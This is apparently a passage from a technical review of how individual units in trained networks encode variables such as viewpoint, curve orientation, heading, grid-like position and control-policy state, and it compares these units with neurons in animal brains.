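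Yildirim and colleagues compared these three layers with three stages of face processing in the macaque brain. Neurons in the first stage respond to particular views of a head. Neurons in the second, an area called AL, respond similarly to mirrored views, such as the left and right profiles. Neurons in the third respond mainly to who the person is.

The researchers used 175 photographs of 25 people in seven poses. For each layer and each brain area, they correlated the responses to every pair of photographs. They described the resulting table as a weighted sum of three idealised patterns: sensitivity to view, mirror symmetry and sensitivity to identity alone. Mirror symmetry was strongest in AL, and layer f4 matched AL best. Across all three stages, the pattern weights for the network and the brain had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.36 for a network trained to identify people.

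Suppose θ is the angle by which a head turns away from the camera. A unit with activation cos θ is mirror-symmetric, because its activation depends on how far the head has turned but not on the direction. But f5 gets all its information from f4 and outputs the pose, including the direction of the turn. If those outputs are accurate, some activity in f4 must differ between left and right turns. Because the comparison covers whole layers, it could easily miss this activity if it is a small share of the total, and it does not show that any single unit in f4 is mirror-symmetric.

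Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, argue that this tuning doesn't require training on pose, or even on faces. Their explanation has two steps. First, a network that learns to classify symmetric objects develops convolutional layers in which flipping the picture also flips the map of activations. If f stands for these layers and g for the flip, then f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), a property called equivariance. Second, a later layer pools activity across the whole map. If the pooling function h ignores where activity occurs, as an average does, then

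h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x)).

The pooled activity is the same for a picture and its mirror image, but can differ between a profile and a frontal view.

They tested this on AlexNet, a 2012 network trained to classify photographs. They showed it 225 objects from nine angles each and measured how much a layer's activity differed between every pair of views. Their index is the correlation between this table of differences and its mirror image, leaving out the frontal view. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer on. Replacing that layer with a plain average over positions gave nearly the same result, as the explanation predicts. In an untrained AlexNet, the index did not jump in this way.

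Farzmahdi and colleagues also trained two networks on the same photographed digits, half of them mirrored, but with different labels. One was trained to give a 7 and a mirrored 7 the same label, and it developed mirror-symmetric tuning to faces, which it had never seen. The other was trained to give them different labels, and its mirror-symmetric tuning stayed low. The tuning therefore came from training the network to ignore reflection, rather than from the mirrored pictures themselves.

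The same explanation may apply to the face network. A person's shape and texture are the same whether the head turns left or right, so ignoring reflection helps the network produce most of its outputs. Yildirim and colleagues claim more broadly that recovering a face's physical properties produces all three stages in the right order. They found no layer in the identity-trained network that matched AL best. Farzmahdi and colleagues found that mirror symmetry also peaked in the later layers of such networks, but the two groups measured it differently. Farzmahdi and colleagues object that idealised patterns include assumptions unrelated to symmetry, such as how far apart different faces should be.

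Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed an earlier report of mirror-symmetric units in untrained networks, but found that many of the units that met the earlier study's criterion had clearly asymmetric tuning. Under a stricter criterion, the first fully connected layer of a trained network had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units as the same layer in untrained networks.

For each object, they then chose the unit whose tuning curve correlated best with its own reflection. They used reverse correlation with 5,000 random masks per picture to find which pixels mattered. Keeping only the most important pixels preserved the symmetric tuning, and greying them out destroyed it. Shuffling the remaining patches also largely preserved the tuning, so it came mostly from local features such as wheels and hardly at all from their arrangement. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the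 same units by both correlation and noise, but its network was a classifier and did not output pose.

The explanation describes one way mirror-symmetric tuning can arise. It held across several convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt (2022), but a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and isn't convolutional, did not show the effect.

### Curve detectors

The most detailed evidence for single units tuned to orientation comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten units in a middle layer, 3b. Each unit responds most to curves facing one way and gradually less as the curve rotates, so its tuning curve is a bump. Together, the ten units cover most orientations, forming a population code that the network wasn't trained to produce.

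Tuning curves alone could not rule out that the units were responding to something that often accompanies curves. Many of the pictures that excited one unit most were of clocks, for example. The researchers therefore ran several other tests:

- One of them sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the unit's activations. Clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of its average activation. Many of the other pictures that excited it turned out to contain faint curves that the labeller had missed.
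- They drew artificial curves and varied the orientation and radius separately. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The units tolerated a wide range of radii, and changes in colour and brightness made little difference.
- They replaced the curves with sharp angles. These excited the units less, and gradually rounding the corners increased the response.

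The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations. Averaging a tuning curve over many pictures would smooth out this irregularity, so a bump in the curve does not guarantee that the unit gives a reliable reading from one picture.

Cammarata and colleagues say that curves themselves cause the units to fire, but their tests don't show how much the classifier's answers depend on those units.

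The ten curve detectors leave gaps at some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) searched for the missing curves with sparse autoencoders, networks that express a layer's activity as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. It found directions that closely matched the known units and others that filled several of the gaps. The network had therefore encoded those orientations in combinations of units, which a search limited to single units had missed.

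*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both descriptions break up a single object. As a curve rotates, the layer's activity traces a closed loop, and a bump-tuned unit or a single learned direction captures only part of it. The paper's method can assign a feature a small subspace instead of a single direction. One such feature stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the entire loop. So whether InceptionV1 has ten curve features, several more or only one depends partly on what the method allows a feature to be. The ten units are still bump-tuned, but they don't fully explain how the layer encodes orientation.

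### Rotating the training images

If training doesn't specify which orientations units should prefer, the training images may determine their preferences. Upright photographs contain more vertical and horizontal contours than diagonal ones. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, rotated a large photo collection by 0, 22.5 or 45 degrees and trained four copies of the classifier VGG-16 on each version. A soft circular mask hid the edges of the pictures, which would otherwise have added straight lines.

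They tested the networks on photographs filtered to contain contours near a single orientation, with 48 pictures for each of 180 orientations in a test set. For each unit, they fitted a bump to the tuning curve and computed the Fisher information,

(slope of the tuning curve)² / (variance of the activation),

which measures how well the unit distinguishes nearby orientations. Adding this up over a layer gave a profile of the layer's precision.

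In networks trained on upright pictures, many units in the deeper layers preferred vertical or horizontal orientations, and these units also tended to have the narrowest tuning. When the training pictures were rotated by 22.5 or 45 degrees, the preferred orientations shifted by the same amount. The square pixel grid cannot explain the preference, because the grid was the same in all the networks. In untrained networks, the Fisher information was almost the same at every orientation, which shows that training produced the bias, although untrained networks could still carry plenty of information about orientation.

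Precision was highest about 5 degrees to either side of the most common orientations and dipped at those orientations. A bump is least informative at its peak, so the many narrow bumps centred on the common orientations explain the dips. A theory that the network maximises information about orientation predicts a single peak in precision at each common orientation. Henderson and Serences suggest that a classifier may benefit more from detecting common orientations than from measuring them precisely.

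The bias appeared within the first 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, before accuracy levelled off. The paper describes this timing as consistent with a role in classification, but it is weak evidence that the network uses the bias to classify images.

The layer where the bias first appears depends on the test images. With filtered photographs, it emerged in the middle layers and grew with depth. Many units in the first layer already preferred vertical or horizontal orientations when tested with fine stripes. The filtered photographs contained mostly coarse patterns, and units that see only a few pixels may be unable to detect them.

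### What the training target changes

In a regression network, the format of the target largely determines the tuning near the output. Hoffmann's single output rises steadily with position and the population outputs have bumps because their targets have those shapes. Tuning in the last hidden layer can be almost as predictable. If the layer's activity collapses as Andriopoulos and colleagues described, its units have monotone tuning to a raw position and sinusoidal tuning to an angle that the network outputs as a cosine and a sine. These codes are trivial because the output requires the variable. The mirror symmetry in f4 is more interesting because it doesn't simply copy the pose target.

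A classifier isn't trained to output orientation, so an orientation code inside it is not a trivial result of its training target, and the code doesn't have to last until the output. InceptionV1's curve detectors are cleanest in layer 3b, while earlier ones also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Cammarata and colleagues think that similar units in the next layer, 4a, are better understood as detectors of real objects. For example, one that seemed to prefer upward-facing curves was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. In VGG-16, by contrast, many units in the first fully connected layer were still narrowly tuned to orientation.

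Single-peaked tuning curves are also less typical when the stimulus is a whole object. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex and convolutional networks* (2016) found that units in AlexNet and VGG-16 usually had several peaks as an object rotated, while neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex usually have one. A unit that detects a local feature would have several peaks if the feature came into view at several angles.

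Whether a unit's tuning looks monotone or bump-shaped also depends on the range tested. *Beyond topography* (2025) tests networks trained to classify digits and small photographs with rings of 13 different radii. It labels a unit as increasing if the correlation between its activation and the radius is above 0.8, and as decreasing if the correlation is below −0.8. It then checks the remaining units for a Gaussian bump. But the test would also label a unit as increasing if it had a Gaussian bump centred on the largest ring with a standard deviation of half the tested range, because its activation would have a correlation of 0.99 with the radius. The picture may not have room for a larger ring that would show the activation falling again.

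## Heading and position in networks that integrate velocity

An image network can work out a bar's angle from one picture. Other networks receive only changes, such as how fast an animal is turning, and have to add them up. Given a starting heading θ(0), the heading at step t is

θ(t) = θ(0) + Σ ω(s) Δt,

where ω(s) is the angular velocity at step s and Δt is the length of a step. Adding up speed and direction of travel in the same way gives a position. Neuroscientists call this path integration, and it lets a foraging rodent return home in a roughly straight line without external cues. Since no single input contains the running total, the network has to hold it in its activity, which requires recurrent connections. Researchers can then ask which units store the total and which ones update it.

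### A network that tracks heading

In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang, Chin and Wei trained a network of 100 recurrent units to track heading. The total input xᵢ to unit i changes according to

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼrⱼ + Σₖ Vᵢₖ Iₖ + bᵢ + noise,

and the unit's activity is rᵢ = max(0, tanh xᵢ). Here W contains the recurrent weights, V the input weights and b a constant for each unit. With no input, xᵢ decays over a time τ of 250 milliseconds, but a trial lasts 12.5 seconds, so only the recurrent connections can preserve the heading.

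The external inputs I are the angular velocity at each step and the sine and cosine of the starting angle. Two weighted sums of the units' activity have to match the sine and cosine of the current heading. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on squared activity. The connections start random, with no imposed structure except that no unit connects to itself.

The task requires the network to represent heading and angular velocity, but it does not specify how individual units should be tuned or how the two variables should be distributed among them.

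After training, 12 units were silent. The researchers plotted the activity of the other 88 against both heading and angular velocity, and found two classes:

- **Compass units** have bump-shaped tuning to heading and respond little to angular velocity.
- **Shifters** are also tuned to heading, but their activity depends on the direction of turning as well. One group is more active during clockwise turns and the other during anticlockwise turns.

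The preferred headings of the compass units covered the circle roughly evenly, and so did those of each group of shifters. The untrained network showed no pronounced joint tuning to heading and velocity, so these classes result from training.

Even the compass units depend somewhat on velocity. Their preferred headings move in the direction of the turn, so a tuning curve averaged over clockwise and anticlockwise turns would be too wide. For shifters, a curve for heading alone would miss the velocity tuning that distinguishes them from compass units.

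The mix of unit types also depends on the training data. Networks trained on slow turns developed more compass units, and networks trained on fast turns developed more shifters. The researchers suggest that slow turns mainly require a stable memory, whereas fast turns require rapid updating.

### How the connections move a bump

When the units in each class are lined up by preferred heading, their activity forms a bump centred near the current heading. Compass units keep the bump in place by exciting other compass units with similar preferences and inhibiting those with opposite ones.

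Shifters have asymmetric connections. An anticlockwise shifter excites compass units whose preferred headings lie slightly anticlockwise of its own and inhibits those on the clockwise side. Clockwise shifters do the reverse.

A simplified calculation shows why this moves the bump. Suppose that the bump is at ψ and that each group of shifters sends the compass units a cosine-shaped input, displaced by an angle δ. If the two groups have strengths s₊ (anticlockwise) and s₋ (clockwise), a compass unit with preferred heading θᵢ receives

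s₊ cos(θᵢ − ψ − δ) + s₋ cos(θᵢ − ψ + δ).

The sum is another cosine, and its peak is displaced from the bump by

arctan[(s₊ − s₋) tan δ / (s₊ + s₋)].

When the network isn't turning, the two groups are equally strong, so the displacement is zero and the bump stays still. With δ = 30 degrees, s₊ = 1.2 and s₋ = 0.8, the input peaks 6.6 degrees anticlockwise of the bump and pulls it that way. The shifters' own bumps move with it, so the pull continues throughout the turn.

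If one group is missing, so that s₋ is zero, the input given by the formula always peaks the full 30 degrees anticlockwise of the bump. The bump should therefore drift anticlockwise even when the angular velocity is zero.

Cueva, Wang, Chin and Wei found this drift when they cut the connections from clockwise shifters to all units while the network was holding a constant heading. All three bumps and the reported heading rotated anticlockwise. Cutting the anticlockwise shifters' connections caused a clockwise drift. When they cut both groups' connections, the compass units still held a stable bump.

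Cutting the compass units' connections replaced the bumps in all three classes with diffuse activity, so the network could not output its heading accurately. When the researchers restored the connections, a bump formed again without external input.

They also cut the shifters' connections during steady turns. Without the clockwise shifters, the network was much worse at tracking clockwise turns and overestimated the speed of anticlockwise ones. The overestimate also fits the calculation, because clockwise shifters stay weakly active during anticlockwise turns and normally slow the bump.

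These lesions are strong evidence that the network uses both classes and that the classes have different functions. But each lesion disconnected an entire class, so it does not show how much any one unit matters.

The network also resembles the heading system of the fruit fly, in which neurons tuned to turning direction connect asymmetrically to a ring of compass neurons. Silencing these shifter neurons impairs the fly's ability to integrate turns. However, each shifter in the fly connects to a single compass neuron, while those in the trained network connect to many. The researchers describe most of the comparison as qualitative because few measurements from animals are available.

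### Returning to the ring

A network that adds up velocities also accumulates errors. Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, derived how a noisy network should update its activity r to track a changing state s. Their solution minimises an upper bound on the error one step at a time, and has two parts:

Δr = σ² ∇ log p(r) Δt + D⁺ Δf(s).

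Here σ is the size of the noise, p(r) is how often the network's activity takes the value r, f(s) is the target output, and D⁺ converts a change in the output into a change in activity. The first term pushes the activity towards patterns that occur often, which removes noise. The second term updates the activity to follow changes in the state.

In the head-direction network, the compass units' connections seem to do the first job and the shifters the second. The derivation does not require this division, since both terms apply to the activity of the whole population. It predicts that a network without velocity input will move among the patterns it normally uses, because noise disturbs the activity and the first term returns it to one of them. Krishna and colleagues found this behaviour in networks trained to track heading or position.

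A simpler model shows what happens when nothing corrects the errors. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A minimalistic representation model for head direction system*, assigned each of 100 headings x a vector v(x). They trained the vectors together with a matrix B so that a small turn dx would give

v(x + dx) = v(x) + Bv(x) dx.

The vector v(x) for each heading x had to have non-negative entries and a length of 1. Individual entries developed bump-shaped tuning, and the vectors formed a ring. Without the constraint against negative values, rotating the vectors would leave the loss unchanged, so the objective would not favour bumps on individual units. Even with both constraints, the objective does not strictly require a heading code, because the loss would also be zero if every heading had the same vector and B were zero, although training did not end at that solution.

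Small errors accumulated over repeated updates. In a 100-dimensional version trained on turns of up to 18 degrees, the average error over sequences of 50 turns was 0.765 radians, or 44 degrees. Intermittently decoding the heading and replacing the activity with the stored vector for that heading reduced the error to 0.010 radians, or 0.6 degrees. The compass units' connections appear to make the same kind of correction within the head-direction network.

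### Grid-like units

Position in a room is harder to encode than heading because it has two dimensions and doesn't wrap around. In 2005 neuroscientists reported neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex that each fire at many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal lattice. These grid cells are grouped into modules, and all cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. The lattice differs between modules.

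This arrangement makes updating easy. Suppose a module of three units covers a corridor, with each unit active for 10 centimetres in turn and the sequence repeating every 30 centimetres. A 10-centimetre step to the right moves activity from the first unit to the second, the second to the third, or the third to the first, wherever the animal is. This module can't distinguish positions 30 centimetres apart, but adding a second module of four units that repeats every 40 centimetres lets the two together distinguish 12 positions with seven units. Distinguishing the same positions with place cells, which each fire in one part of a room, would take 12 units.

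Researchers had already built networks with these properties by hand. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes one that integrates velocity and reproduces grid-like responses. Training raised the question of whether such units would appear without anyone designing the connections.

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained 100 recurrent units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. The units used a tanh activation function, which allows negative activity. Training included noise and penalties on activity and on the input and output weights. The animal was often stationary, for example 90 per cent of the time, so the network also had to store its position.

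Some units became active at regularly spaced places that formed a lattice. Others responded along parallel bands or next to part of a wall, and most of the rest had stable but irregular spatial patterns of activity. The lattices were rectangular in square rooms and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal rooms. They repeated fewer times than the lattices of real grid cells and did not come in a range of spacings. Grid-like units did not appear when the researchers removed the noise or the penalty on activity.

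The units also responded to the inputs. The activity of many units varied linearly with speed, but that of wall units hardly changed. The units most strongly tuned to direction had weak, irregular maps of position, while direction tuning in grid-like units ranged from weak to strong. A label such as "grid unit" therefore leaves out some of what the unit encodes.

Wall units appeared early in training and may help explain how the network stayed accurate on paths at least 10,000 times as long as those it trained on. The network received no direct signal that it was near a wall, but the simulated animal had to change direction there. Errors grew between encounters with walls and shrank after them. The researchers suggest that wall-related activity corrects these errors, but they did not remove the wall units to test this.

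The grid-like units cannot encode position on their own. Any weighted sum of units that all repeat with the same spacing also repeats, but x and y do not, so units without that periodicity must also contribute to the output.

In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a large navigation system that also learned from rewards (*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*). The units were in a feedforward layer regularised with dropout. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) note a later concern that the units were no more grid-like than smoothed noise (*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*).

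Researchers score how grid-like a unit is by shifting its activity map against itself and plotting the correlation for every shift. For a hexagonal lattice, this plot looks the same after a rotation of 60 or 120 degrees, but not after 30, 90 or 150. A common grid score correlates the plot with rotated copies of itself, then subtracts the highest correlation at 30, 90 and 150 degrees from the lowest at 60 and 120. A map of smoothed noise with only a few blobs can score well by chance.

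In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) report grid-like activity in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They interpret this as a sign that grid codes are broadly effective. A grid-like unit is therefore weak evidence that a network integrates velocity.

### What the target contributes

In 2019 Sorscher and colleagues proposed a theory of when hexagonal grids should appear. They trained their networks to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells rather than to output coordinates. Each place cell's tuning was a narrow Gaussian bump minus a wider one, which produces a dip around the central peak.

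The dip changes which spatial frequencies are strongest in the targets. Any map of a room can be written as a sum of waves, which look like parallel stripes. In a plain Gaussian bump, the waves with the longest wavelengths are the strongest. Subtracting a wider bump weakens them, so waves of intermediate wavelength become the strongest. If the wider bump has twice the standard deviation of the narrow one and the same total, the strongest waves have a wavelength of about 6.5 times the narrow bump's standard deviation. A layer with limited capacity reproduces the targets best by encoding those waves.

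Waves of that width can point in any direction, and non-negative activity helps to determine how they combine. A unit that adds several equal waves needs an offset large enough to keep its lowest value at zero. The table compares three patterns, with each wave varying between −1 and 1:

| Pattern | Variance | Offset needed | Squared offset per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wave: stripes | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
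| Two waves 90° apart: square grid | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Three waves 60° apart: hexagonal grid | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Of the three patterns, the hexagonal one needs the smallest offset for a given variance, so it uses the least activity. This extends the earlier energy argument from independent variables to a plane. Dorrell and Whittington write that Dordek and colleagues attribute the change from square to hexagonal grids to this kind of efficiency, while Sorscher and colleagues attribute it to interactions between three waves.

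Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022) that the grid-like units in earlier work came from choices separate from path integration, such as how the researchers encoded the target. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues reported in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that networks trained to integrate paths almost always succeed, but almost never develop grid-like tuning unless researchers introduce it by a separate mechanism.

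In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied that these results agreed with their theory, which holds that hexagonal grids appear reliably when certain conditions are met and do not appear otherwise. The dispute also involved the code for the 2019 work. FieteLab's *Sorscher 2022 Reproduction* states that the 2022 paper could not reproduce key findings, and that Sorscher and colleagues released their code after the paper had been reviewed. Schaeffer's group then rewrote that code in a newer framework for further analysis.

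Both sides accept that networks can integrate paths without developing grids, and that the target affects whether grids appear, but they disagree about what follows. The theory would explain why grids appear in the brain if its special target described place cells accurately, but a plain Gaussian fits real place cells better. Dorrell and Whittington report that many targets that are more realistic produce no grids in this framework. They consider this a more serious problem than the need for carefully chosen parameters, because the brain could use those parameters.

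When researchers optimise a non-negative code for the special place cells without requiring path integration, the lattices fall into two groups oriented 30 degrees apart. When they add path integration, the lattices line up, as they do within a real module. So the target may produce the hexagonal pattern, while path integration aligns the lattices.

### Where the dispute stands

Later models obtain grids without the special place cells. A common replacement is a distance-preserving loss, which encourages the activity to change in proportion to the length of a small step Δx in the room. Combined with path integration, non-negative activity and a fixed total activity, this loss can produce one module of units with aligned hexagonal firing patterns.

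Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned grid modules emerge as the best solution, one by Dorrell and colleagues and the other by Schaeffer and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues are also the leading critics of the earlier claims. Their networks used a different weight matrix for each movement, with extra losses that limited activity, preserved distances and separated the codes for different places.

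Both models reward the network for separating positions with similar codes, but give little further reward once two codes are far enough apart. Dorrell and Whittington argue that this favours several modules. With the seven-unit corridor code, recognising one position requires checking that two particular units are both active, which a weighted sum of their activity cannot do by itself. Several modules therefore help little when the objective is based on linear readouts.

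The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* concludes that grid cells are an accurate code for position that allows path integration under biological constraints, but acknowledges that the exact set of necessary constraints is unclear. Researchers can use a model to test whether a function leads to grid cells if the constraints are already justified, or to look for the necessary constraints if the function is already known. A referee's report that eLife published with the review says that earlier network studies were criticized for trying to do both at once, and that the review does not separate the two clearly enough.

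*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network that developed grid-like tuning in units driven by recurrent connections and place-like tuning in units driven by the input. Both appeared without an explicit motion signal when successive sensory observations changed smoothly along the path. Hiding a larger share of the input prevented grid-like patterns but not place-like units. The amount of grid-like tuning also varied more than that of place-like tuning between random starting weights, perhaps partly because the usual grid score is so sensitive.

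The strongest evidence against treating a grid-like unit as the path integrator comes from two studies, described by Dorrell and Whittington, in which ordinary recurrent networks continued to integrate paths without their grid-like units. In these networks, the band-like units performed the integration.

*Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* (2025) examined this mechanism by sorting units according to their spatial tuning and pruning the connections between groups. Chu and colleagues found that band units integrate velocity and pass the result to grid units, which output the location. Each group of band units tracks movement along one direction with a ring of activity similar to that of the head-direction network. Two such directions are enough to determine movement on a plane.

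The brain appears to use a different mechanism. Some of its cells are tuned to both a grid of positions and a heading, and their estimated connections resemble those of shifters, with each cell projecting to grid cells displaced along its preferred direction. Dorrell and Whittington know of no trained network that has developed this mechanism. A network can therefore reproduce the tuning of grid cells without reproducing how the brain updates their activity.

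### Two orientations in memory

Storing several variables at once creates another problem for single-unit descriptions. Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, trained networks of 100 recurrent units to remember the orientations of two lines, θ and φ, shown one after the other. The network received both lines through the same 32 orientation-tuned inputs, with a delay of variable length after each line. It then output cos 2θ and sin 2θ for the first line and cos 2φ and sin 2φ for the second.

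During the first delay, activity lay on a ring. During the second, it filled about four dimensions, with the first four principal components explaining 93 per cent of its variance. Its shape resembled a Clifford torus, which combines two circles in separate planes:

(cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 2φ, sin 2φ).

On the Clifford torus, a given change in θ always moves the activity the same distance. An ordinary doughnut-shaped surface also has a point for every pair of orientations, but there the distance depends on φ. If the doughnut's main radius is 2 and its tube has radius 1, the same small change in θ moves the activity three times as far on the outer edge as on the inner edge. The accuracy of the memory of θ would therefore depend on the value of φ.

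Cueva and colleagues tested for this difference by holding one orientation fixed and varying the other. The planes for the two orientations were nearly perpendicular, while the planes for one orientation stayed nearly parallel as the other changed. The result is less surprising because the four target outputs already have this geometry. However, the same geometry appeared when the networks had to output the orientations in the same tuned format as the inputs, and with different activation functions and training algorithms.

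Most units were tuned to only one line at a time. The planes would stay perpendicular even if the layer's activity were rotated, so perpendicular planes do not require this tuning. The reported training loss did not penalize activity, so the energy argument does not directly explain this separation.

Many units also changed their tuning between the two delays. A unit that encoded the first line before the second appeared might not encode it afterwards. The researchers think this protects the first memory by moving it to other patterns of activity. Both lines enter through the same fixed connections, so if the same units continued to store the first line, the second would overwrite it.

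A tuning curve recorded during one delay can therefore be wrong for the next, even though the network still stores information about the line. Averaging over both delays could make a strongly tuned unit look weakly tuned. A probe fitted during the first delay may also fail during the second, even if a probe fitted during the second would succeed.

The task affects whether the two codes stay separate. In another version, the network also had to report whether the second line was clockwise or anticlockwise of the first. When it was shown lines at 50 and 53 degrees, the orientations it reported were correlated and further apart than the real ones, as people's reports are, but only if the units had been noisy during training. In that network, the planes were further from perpendicular, and those for different values of the same orientation were no longer parallel.

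### Irregular units and a clean ring

The classical models of heading and position need regular connections and tuning curves that are identical except for their preferred values. Neurons in the brain are rarely this uniform, and many units in Cueva and Wei's network weren't either. *Learning to represent continuous variables in heterogeneous neural networks* (Darshan and Rivkind, 2021) develops a theory of trained networks that store a continuous variable despite diverse tuning and irregular connections.

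Consider two units with

r₁ = cos θ + sin 3θ, r₂ = cos θ − sin 3θ.

Two units can each have an irregular tuning curve with several peaks, while half their sum is exactly cos θ. Another pair can provide sin θ in the same way. To remember the angle θ, the network only needs connections that hold the activity at any point on the closed curve that the units trace together, and return it there after a small disturbance. The individual units do not need tuning curves with a single peak.

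In Darshan and Rivkind's theory, training a network on a small set of stimuli is enough for it to store a continuous range of values. But if the curve that the population's activity traces is too complicated, it attracts nearby activity less strongly and may become unstable. The shape of the curve and the irregularity of the connections also affect how the network responds to new inputs.

While the head-direction network stored a constant heading, two principal components captured 91 per cent of the variance in its activity, which formed a clear ring when plotted on them. Irregular units could produce the same ring, so the evidence for compass units comes from the tuning of individual units, their connections and the different effects of cutting each class. In networks with irregular units, an experimenter who keeps only the units with clean tuning bumps may discard much of the code.

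## Position, velocity and hidden state in control policies

A network trained to report a heading or a position has to keep that quantity in its activity, but a control policy only has to output actions. The policy can discard any part of the physical state that doesn't affect what it should do, now or later, and it can combine the rest in whatever way its actions require.

A controller that balances a pole shows how this affects single units. Let θ be the pole's tilt and ω its angular velocity, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The controller pushes against the tilt with a force proportional to

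u = θ + 0.5ω.

One unit that carries u = θ + 0.5ω is enough for this task. If θ and ω are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the variance of u is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Its correlation with the tilt is 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89, and its correlation with the velocity is 0.5/√1.25 ≈ 0.45. An experimenter might therefore report an angle unit with some velocity tuning. But the unit encodes neither variable alone, because an activation of 1 can come from a motionless pole with a tilt of 1, an upright pole moving at a velocity of 2, or many states in between.

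Partial correlation doesn't solve the problem. It is 1 for both variables, because the unit's activation and either variable together determine the other exactly. A linear probe on this unit can also mislead. It predicts the tilt with an R² of 0.8, which looks like a fairly good angle code. A better test is to probe the layer for 0.5θ − ω, which is uncorrelated with u. The R² is 0 if the layer has kept only the action and 1 if it still holds both variables.

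The correlations also depend on how the policy moves the pole. As a pole returns to upright after a disturbance, it moves left if it is tilted right. If θ and ω have a correlation of −0.8 in such recordings, the unit's correlation with the tilt is still 0.89, but its correlation with the velocity changes sign, to −0.45, even though the unit computes the same function as before.

### Velocity as an input or an inference

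A policy that receives both θ and ω only has to add them up. Now suppose that it receives the tilt at two successive moments, 0.1 time units apart. The velocity is then (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)/0.1, and the action becomes

u = θₜ + 5(θₜ − θₜ₋₁) = 6θₜ − 5θₜ₋₁.

This is again a single weighted sum of the inputs, so no unit has to carry velocity on the way to the action.

If the policy receives only the current tilt, it needs a memory, because the right push depends on whether the pole is falling or recovering. The simplest memory is a recurrent unit that stores the previous tilt. The correlation between this unit's activation and the current tilt is close to 1, so someone looking at its tuning curve would classify it as an angle unit. But the network uses it only to compute the velocity.

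Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018), in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, trained small controllers with and without a velocity input. They started from a circuit that makes the worm *C. elegans* move forwards or backwards when something taps its dish. They kept the wiring and used random search to adjust the connection strengths and the cells' electrical properties. Most observed variables each enter the circuit through two sensory units, one active for positive values and the other for negative ones. These units encode tilt or position only because the researchers connected them to those inputs.

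When the circuit received the pole's angle and angular velocity, it learned to balance the pole, but the cart drifted slowly towards one end of its track. The circuit had no information about the cart's position with which to correct this drift. Lechner and colleagues therefore replaced the angular velocity with the cart's position. The units respond gradually, so their activity depends on recent inputs and could supply the missing velocity. The researchers do not say whether any unit in this version carries velocity, but they describe one chain of units that kept the pole from falling to the left and a competing chain that kept it from falling to the right.

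### Single units and stages of behaviour

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, also used the worm circuit to park a rover. The circuit had 11 units and 28 connections. Its inputs were a start signal and the rover's x and y coordinates and heading. They trained it in simulation and ran it on a real robot. A unit called AVA was highly active during right turns, and one called AVB was active during left turns.

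Those two results partly reflect a choice made before training, when the researchers assigned the output that AVA drives to right turns and the output that AVB drives to left turns. AVD, which lies further from the output, is more informative. In the earlier work by Lechner and colleagues, its activity was higher during right turns and lower during left turns.

To measure such relationships, Hasani and colleagues plotted each unit's activity against that of an output unit over time. They computed the slope between every pair of successive points and counted the positive and negative slopes. They classed units whose activity mostly rose and fell with the output as positive contributors, units that mostly moved the opposite way as negative contributors, and the rest as switching between phases. The published rule can't produce this classification as written. Under that rule, a unit is positive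 if it has more than half as many positive slopes as negative ones, and negative if the reverse holds. A unit with 60 positive and 40 negative slopes meets both conditions, and no unit with any slopes could fall into the third group. The actual analysis presumably used a stricter threshold. Whatever the threshold, the measure is a form of correlation, so it doesn't justify calling the units "contributors".

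A later measure starts from the state variables. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, fitted a decision tree to each unit, which predicts the unit's activation by asking a series of threshold questions about the state. One path through the tree might be "the angle is positive and the velocity is below 2". They treated each path as a stage or strategy of the behaviour, and then asked whether one unit stood out as the carrier of that path P:

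[I(best unit; P) − I(second-best unit; P)] / H(P).

They averaged this gap over all paths, after correcting for overlapping paths. The gap is 1 if one unit determines the path and the others carry no information about it, and 0 if two units are equally informative.

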